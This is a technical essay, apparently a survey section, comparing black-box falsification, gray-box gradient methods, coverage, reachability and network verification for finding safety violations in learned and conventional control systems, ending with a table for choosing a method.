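In 2022, Song and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Each of their nine systems came with a conventional controller, and they trained 23 replacements by reinforcement learning. They ran four search algorithms on all 32 controllers: CMA-ES, simulated annealing, a version of the Nelder–Mead method, and SOAR, which restarts its search as it learns about the robustness value. Each algorithm had 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. The requirement was always the system's main safety limit, such as keeping a safe distance for 50 seconds.

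The table counts a controller as broken if at least one algorithm found a violation in at least one trial:

| System | Conventional controller | Learned controllers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | broken | 3 of 3 |
| Lane keeping | broken | 3 of 4 |
| Parking | not broken | 2 of 2 |
| Chemical reactor | broken | 0 of 3 |
| Rocket landing | broken | 1 of 1 |
| Fuel control | broken | 2 of 3 |
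| Wind turbine | broken | 0 of 2 |
| Steam condenser | broken | 0 of 3 |
| Water tank | broken | 0 of 2 |
| All systems | 8 of 9 | 11 of 23 |

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. If they are right, this is a serious objection to the argument for black-box testing, because the recommended tests would work worst on the controllers they are meant for.

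The counts don't establish this, because some of the 12 controllers in which the search found no violations may be safe. Earlier in the study, Song and colleagues compared the controllers on 100 random inputs. The conventional controllers for the steam condenser and the water tank overshot their targets and broke the safety limit, while the learned ones gave steadier commands and stayed within it.

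The study's companion web page, *RQ2*, treats some of the unsuccessful searches as a sign of better controllers, but also suggests that learned controllers create more local minima, where a search can get stuck. Deciding between these explanations would take proofs, or much longer searches, for the controllers that the searches failed to break.

The study's design limited the searches to controllers that had passed all 100 random runs, yet four controllers failed on the first simulation in every trial: the conventional one for the steam condenser, both learned ones for parking, and the learned one for rocket landing. Without these four, the counts are 7 of 8 for conventional controllers and 8 of 20 for learned ones.

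The individual results are better evidence of blind spots because they include failures that one algorithm found and another missed. For one of the learned fuel controllers, Nelder–Mead found a violation in all 30 trials, after about seven simulations on average, while simulated annealing and SOAR found none in 30 trials each. On the conventional fuel controller, simulated annealing found a violation in 9 trials and SOAR in 11, but the other two algorithms, including Nelder–Mead, found none.

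Every algorithm in the study failed to break at least one controller that another could. A team that relies on a single algorithm can therefore miss failures that a different one would find in minutes, whether or not the controller is a neural network.

Some learned controllers were easier to break than the conventional one. Nelder–Mead needed about 75 simulations to break the conventional lane-keeping controller, and between 5 and 54 for the three learned ones that it broke. The study is also several years old, and its limit of 300 simulations was a fifth of what the 2026 competition allowed. Newer tools might do better on the same systems.

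### After retraining

Song and colleagues' benchmark is good evidence for the fourth premise. Their policies came from five reinforcement learning algorithms, and the same searches and requirements worked for all of them and for the conventional controllers. A team that replaces a policy only has to connect the new one to the simulator, whereas a white-box tool may first need support for a new type of layer or activation function.

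When a policy changes, the test procedure can stay the same, but the tests have to be run again. Xu and colleagues took 4,547 parking situations that a policy had encountered during training and reran them with the final policy. The outcome changed in 91 of them, with 71 going from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail.

Ninety-one changes are only 2 per cent of the total, but the recorded failure rate was just 2.6 per cent, or about 118 situations. The final policy handled roughly 60 per cent of those correctly. Of its 67 or so failures, 20 were in situations that the controller had once handled correctly. If the developers had rerun only the old failures, they would have missed all 20.

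Uesato and colleagues tested a similar shortcut. They started the final humanoid policy from every pose that had led to a fall during training, beginning with the most recent. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for their predictor. Old failures are worth rerunning because each takes only one simulation, but a new search is still necessary.

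A search that worked well on one policy may also do badly on the next. In the cruise control system, Nelder–Mead found a violation of the requirement in 25 of 30 trials on one learned controller and in only 1 of 30 on another. The two controllers had the same plant and requirement but different training algorithms. A number of simulations that would be ample for testing the first controller would give false reassurance about the second.

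Retraining also invalidates a proof, so white-box methods have no advantage here. They may even be at a disadvantage, because testers can always rerun a black-box test, while a tool that verified the old policy may return "unknown" for the new one.

### What developers need before deployment

The fifth premise depends on what developers do with the failures they find, which they can use to improve the policy. Sakano and colleagues measured how well recorded runs met six requirements, told the designer which ones the policy broke, and had them change the reward and retrain. The share of runs that met a requirement rose by 43.8 per cent on average. The worst violation became less severe for only three of the six requirements, so a policy can improve on most runs without improving on its worst.

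A more direct method is to add the failing situations to the training set. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for ships, using requirements written in signal temporal logic. It builds on work by Wang and colleagues (2020), who used the cross-entropy method to find counterexamples for a braking assistant and a cruise controller. Training on those counterexamples made both controllers safer and better at handling new situations.

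This process has no natural end, though. Once the developers have fixed every known failure, the next search may find nothing, and they still have to decide whether the policy is ready to deploy. That decision depends on how many failures remain, which they have to estimate or prove because a list of fixed failures doesn't show it. Finding failures matters most while the policy still has many.

Black-box methods can estimate a policy's failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) passes or fails a policy based on an upper bound on that rate. In one set of results, the estimated rates under 12 settings were all between 4.0 and 4.9 per cent. Seven settings passed, with upper bounds of 4.5 to 4.7 per cent, and five failed, with bounds of 5.0 to 5.4 per cent. These verdicts are consistent with a limit of 5 per cent, which would be far too high for a car.

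Estimating much lower failure rates requires some form of importance sampling, and Uesato and colleagues use their failure predictor for this too. They test each starting state in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. If the predictor gives one pose a 1 in 100 chance of a fall and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, they test the first ten times as often and count each of its failures a tenth as much. This rule gives the most precise estimate for a given number of runs if the predictions are correct. Wrong predictions increase the number of runs needed for a precise estimate, but the estimate is still right on average as long as no prediction is too close to zero.

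A regulator may want more than an estimate and require proof that a controller never breaks a certain limit, which no number of safe runs could provide. Even a maximum failure rate can be too low to verify in practice with ordinary tests. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and ordinary road tests would have to cover at least that distance to show that it does.

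A regulator would also find it difficult to enforce a demand for proof without access to the controller. A regulator who only scores recorded runs, like the one in Sakano and colleagues' study, could not check a proof about weights that the supplier keeps secret. The developer has the weights, so a regulator that wanted proof would have to make the developer produce it and give an independent checker access to the weights.

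## Using part of the internal structure

Developers who have a policy's weights or the plant's equations can use them to search for failures, even when a proof is infeasible. The best objection to the case for black-box testing is that a purely black-box search wastes this information. How useful the information is depends on which part of the control loop it describes.

### Gradients along a run

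A black-box tester can estimate the gradient of the robustness value only by making many runs. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, get a search direction from a single run. They need linearisations of the closed loop, which are linear approximations of its motion around chosen points on the run. Simulink can compute these block by block, including the blocks of the network, so the tester doesn't have to write out any equations. The method repeats four steps:

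1. It simulates the system and finds the moment when the run came closest to a violation, along with the nearest violating state.
2. It works backwards from that moment through the linearisations, to find how a small change in the input at each earlier time would move the state towards the violating one.
3. It changes the whole input signal and the initial state in that direction, keeps them within their allowed ranges, and simulates again.
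4. If the robustness value fell, it takes a larger step next time. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

Suppose the closed loop follows x' = −x + w, where w is the external input, and x must stay below 1. The run comes closest to 1 at second 5, when x is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. The effect of a change in w on x shrinks by a factor of e every second, so the method raises w in proportion to 0.2 at second 5, 0.074 at second 4 and 0.027 at second 3. One backward pass gives the correction for every moment of the signal, however finely the tester divides it.

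Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested this on a steam condenser with a recurrent network as its controller. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Starting from three different constant inputs, the gradient steps cut the robustness value from around 0.2 to about 0.0003, but never below zero. They then combined the gradient steps with a wider search. One version drew random inputs until 50 in a row had brought no improvement, and only then followed the gradient. Each method had 50 trials of up to 60 seconds:

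| | Random | Simulated annealing | Random with gradients | Annealing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a violation | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Average simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Average lowest robustness value | 0.084 | 0.050 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |

This gain is very large in time as well as in number of simulations, since the combined searches took 13 to 16 seconds on average. But it was measured on one controller, which was trained to imitate a conventional one. The violations are also tiny compared with a pressure range of 0.5, so a small simulator error could account for them. Gradients would be an obvious method to try on the condenser in the 2026 falsification competition, where no tool found a violation for it.

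The method needs smooth activation functions such as tanh. Adding layers without memory increases the computation needed for linearising only in proportion to their number, so network size is not much of an obstacle. A missing plant model is a bigger obstacle, because the gradient has to pass through the plant in every control period and the weights give only the network's part of the gradient. A team whose plant is a video game can compute how the steering command depends on the image, but not how the car's position ten seconds later depends on the first command.

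### Coverage of the network

Measuring coverage requires the network's activations but not the plant equations. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes the usual procedure, in which the tester slightly changes seed inputs and uses coverage to decide which inputs to change further. In the docking network, one could count the hidden neurons whose output has exceeded 0.5 in at least one test. If 400 of the 512 have done so, an input that activates a 401st is worth keeping, even if it doesn't lower the robustness value. FalsifAI applies this idea to neural controllers.

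Coverage can help guide a search through a flat region, where the robustness value gives no direction. This helps only if inputs that exercise more of the network are also more likely to expose errors. The survey calls this the approach's underlying assumption and lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

The assumption may not hold for controllers. The survey, which covers 89 papers on deep learning models in general, defines an error as an output that differs from the expected one for a given input, but a single thrust command has no expected value. The deputy breaks its speed limit through the combined effect of 40 commands, and each command may come from neurons that earlier, safe runs had already activated. A team that wants to use coverage should therefore run its search on its own controller both with and without coverage.

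### Discarding safe branches before the search

Reachability analysis can help a search even when it can't prove the whole system safe. *RampoNN* applies this idea to conventional control code with "if" statements, and uses neural networks only to represent the plant and the requirement.

In each control period, the program takes one of its branches. An engine controller with four branches can therefore take 4¹⁰, or about a million, different sequences of branches in ten periods. The tool narrows them down as follows:

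1. A solver finds the lowest and highest command that each branch can produce.
2. For a given first branch, the tool computes bounds on the plant's states in the remaining periods, and from these a range for the robustness value.
3. If the whole range is above zero, every sequence that starts with this branch is safe, and the tool discards them all. If the range includes zero, the tool adds a second branch and repeats the calculation.
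4. S-TaLiRo, a long-established falsification tool, searches the sequences that remain undecided.

Discarding a single first branch of the engine controller removes about 262,000 sequences, but this works only if the bounds are tight. The developers therefore used networks with Bernstein polynomials as activation functions, and compared them with ReLU networks. For engine models with five layers of 2,048 neurons, the bounds enclosed about 20 times the volume found by random sampling when the networks used Bernstein polynomials, and about 18,700 times when they used ReLU. A version of the tool with ReLU networks could discard almost nothing and ran out of time.

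*RampoNN* reports speeding up the search by up to 98 per cent on a water tank and an engine. It also found more failing sequences than the other methods, while S-TaLiRo alone reached its three-hour limit without finding those that arise only after many periods. However, S-TaLiRo had to search each sequence separately, because the aim was to list every sequence that can fail. A tester who needs only one failure would let it search the whole system at once, and the experiment doesn't show how that would compare.

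The discarded branches are also safe only if the learned plant model is as accurate as its developers assume. The tool widens its bounds to allow for the model's error, but someone has to supply a limit on that error.

A developer can use the tool's results while writing the code. The first version of the engine controller had no branches, and the tool found a violation in 40 seconds. The second version added a stricter rule for speeds above 80. This removed the first fault but created another at the switch between the two rules, which the tool found in about a minute. The third version had four branches, and the tool had found no violation after 17 minutes.

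A neural policy with 512 ReLU neurons has far too many branches to list, because each neuron can be on or off. A tester can instead divide the initial set and skip the parts that a tool has proved safe. For the docking controller, a search for failures could skip the quarter of the initial set that JuliaReach proved safe. The gain would be modest, because the states with the smallest margins are all in the other three quarters.

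### A known plant and an opaque controller

Yang and Ozay use the plant's equations to choose which inputs to test on a controller they can't inspect. A small example shows one step of their method. A car approaching an obstacle has a sideways position x, and in the last period before the obstacle it can move one metre left or right. It crashes if it ends up less than one metre from the centre. The sensor can be wrong by up to half a metre.

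If the sensor reads 0, the true position could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. A car at 0.3 crashes if it goes left, and a car at −0.3 crashes if it goes right. The tester can therefore work out from the plant and the sensor alone that the reading 0 is dangerous whatever the controller does. The tester then runs the controller on that reading. If the controller goes right, every true position from −0.5 up to, but not including, 0 leads to a crash. These positions become the new target, and the tester looks for a reading one period earlier from which the car can reach them. The search stops when it reaches an allowed initial state.

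With exact sensor readings, the controller could avoid all of these crashes by going left. The method is designed to find failures that depend on wrong readings. These failures often occur where a controller switches between two decisions. In one example, where dozens of random simulations had shown no violation, two cars reach a junction at the same time, each with a slightly wrong estimate of the other's position. Each car's controller computes that its own car has priority, and the cars collide.

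For a neural controller that steers around an obstacle, the method found a violation in about 21 seconds, while S-TaLiRo ran for 96 minutes without finding one. Across the eight controllers on which Yang and Ozay ran both methods, S-TaLiRo succeeded on only one. They call the comparison unfair because S-TaLiRo did not have the plant's equations. But it gives developers who have those equations some idea of how much they help. The comparison is less informative for the two slowest controllers, where S-TaLiRo had time for only 50 and 100 iterations.

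The method also failed on 7 of 18 randomly generated problems, where the run it found started outside the initial set and so was not a counterexample. In the other 11, it found a violation from an allowed initial state. These violations were hard to find by chance, since only 4 of 110 random simulations from the same starting states violated the requirement. All the controllers in this test used model predictive control rather than neural networks.

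The tester only queries the controller, so the controller's size hardly matters. Yang and Ozay tested a network that steers a car past a parked truck using an image of 3,072 numbers, and found a collision in about 41 seconds. They treated the camera and the network as one block and searched over errors in the car's position, which takes only two numbers to describe. The main limit is the plant, which has to be close to linear and can have up to four state variables for their exact calculations or about ten for their approximate ones.

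### Learning equations that nobody has

A tester without any equations can try to recover them from runs. Kötz and colleagues do this with a tool called FalConN, which needs no access to the inside of the system. It trains a small neural network to predict how fast each state variable changes, then looks for a short formula that gives nearly the same predictions. An optimiser can then use the formula's exact gradients to choose the input at every time step. The tester runs the real system on these inputs and, if it meets the requirement, uses the new run to improve the next model. Engineers who know part of the plant's equations can include them, so the network has to learn only the rest.

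The optimiser needs a smooth robustness value, but a minimum has a kink wherever two margins are equal. FalConN replaces the minimum of margins a₁, a₂, … with

−(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + e^(−k·a₂) + …)

and sets k to 2. For margins of 3 and 3.2 this gives about 2.74 instead of 3, and lowering either margin lowers the result. The price is an occasional false alarm. Two margins of 0.1 give about −0.25, although neither is negative, which is one more reason to check every candidate on the real system.

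Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the levitating magnet from the falsification competition and copied the other tools' results from the 2024 edition. The table shows the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations, when tools could choose the shape of their signals:

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK | ForeSee | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
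| β = 0.03 | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (122.8) | 10 (38.6) |
| β = 0.04 | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 6 (963.7) | no figure |
| NNx | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | no figure | no figure |

FalConN had at most ten simulations per trial. Its abstract claims that it needs "orders of magnitude fewer" experiments than methods that don't model the dynamics. This is true compared with ForeSee with β at 0.04, but compared with random testing with β at 0.03, the factor is about 13. FReaK, which also learns a model of the system, was slightly better than FalConN on that requirement and more reliable on NNx.

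The two tools that learn the dynamics did best on this benchmark, which suits them because it has no gear changes or other switches. Kötz and colleagues leave extending FalConN to systems with switches for future work. The figures count only simulations, not the time spent on training, fitting formulas and optimising. That time matters little if each simulation takes an hour. The transmission model runs in 0.36 seconds and has gears, so FalConN would probably be a poor choice for it.

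### Asking a network verifier for a counterexample

A team that has the controller's weights and a simple plant can use a network verifier to search for failures. The hard part is turning a question about a long run into one about a single command.

Suppose a car's offset x from the middle of its lane must stay between −1 and 1 metre. In each period, x changes by the steering command u, which is between −0.5 and 0.5, plus a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. If x + u is always between −0.8 and 0.8, the disturbance can't push the car out of the lane, and the same argument applies in the next period. A good controller can always meet this condition, since even a car at x = 1 can steer to 0.5. The verifier looks for an x between −1 and 1 at which the network's command puts x + u outside that range. For example, if the network outputs −0.05 at x = 0.9, then x + u is 0.85, and a disturbance of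 0.2 takes the car to 1.05.

If the verifier proves that no such x exists, the car stays in its lane indefinitely. The range from −1 to 1 is a barrier certificate, and engineers can find it from the plant's equations before training any network.

A counterexample may not show a real failure, because the closed loop may never reach the state that the verifier found. If the network keeps the car within 0.3 metres of the middle, its command at 0.9 metres doesn't matter. The disturbance can also be unrealistic. Much of the disturbance comes from bends in the road, which the car can see in advance, so a check that allows any bend at any moment will report failures on roads that nobody would build. Giving the network and the check the same preview of the road reduces these false alarms. Researchers have used this approach to find counterexamples in three lane-keeping networks within minutes. This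 is fast enough to be practical, but it doesn't show whether a black-box search would have been slower.

A tester can check such a counterexample with little computation by simulating the closed loop from allowed initial states. If any runs come close to the counterexample state, the tester has found a real failure, or at least a good place to search for one.

### Simulate first, then prove

The white-box tools in the 2026 verification competition also use black-box testing. CORA and CROWN-Reach start by simulating random runs, and attempt a proof only if none of them violates the requirement. In the aircraft collision benchmark, according to Sasaki and colleagues, the violations CROWN-Reach found came from random simulation. Anyone who could run the model could have found them without the weights.

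This order saves time because a single violation makes a proof impossible. CROWN-Reach needed almost 58 minutes to prove the quadrotor safe. If one run in a hundred had been unsafe, 300 random runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. At 0.36 seconds each, those runs would have taken less than two minutes.

Random runs are a weak first step for a policy that fails rarely. A team could use a guided search instead before starting a long proof. If the proof fails, the team could search the parts of the initial set that the tool left undecided. The competition didn't test either step, but a team attempting a proof would already have most of the programs needed for both.

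### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the tester can access, how long a run takes, what the controller is like, and what the tester needs to claim. In the table, "measured" means someone compared the method with an alternative on the same system, or recorded what the method could prove. "Judgement" means the recommendation follows from how the method works.

| Access | Time per run | Controller | Claim needed | Try first | Basis |
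|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only | Under a second | Any size | One failure | Random runs, then several different search algorithms | Measured on 32 controllers by Song and colleagues |
| Runs only | Minutes or hours | Any size, in a system without sudden switches | One failure | A learned model of the system, as in FReaK or FalConN | Fewer runs measured on the magnet; its value for slow simulators is judgement |
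| Runs and training records | Any | Any size, rarely fails | One failure | A failure predictor | Measured on two tasks by Uesato and colleagues |
| Runs only | Under a second | Any size | Upper limit on the failure rate | Independent random runs | Calculation |
| Linearised closed loop | Under a second | Smooth activation functions | One failure | Random search or annealing, with gradient steps | Measured on one controller by Yaghoubi and Fainekos |
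| Activations, but no plant equations | Under a second | Any neural network | One failure | Black-box search, with coverage if the robustness value is flat | Judgement |
| Plant equations and controller queries | Any | Any size, no memory | One failure caused by sensor errors | Backward search from the unsafe states | Measured by Yang and Ozay, against a tool without the equations |
| Control code and a plant model | Any | Few branches | All failing sequences of branches | Discard safe branches, then search | Measured on two systems in *RampoNN* |
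| Weights and plant equations | Under a second | Up to about 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs | Proof for a fixed time | Simulation, then reachability analysis | Proofs measured in the 2026 competition; the order is judgement |
| Weights and simple plant equations | Any | Within reach of a network verifier | Proof for unlimited time | A safe set from the plant, then a network verifier | Judgement |
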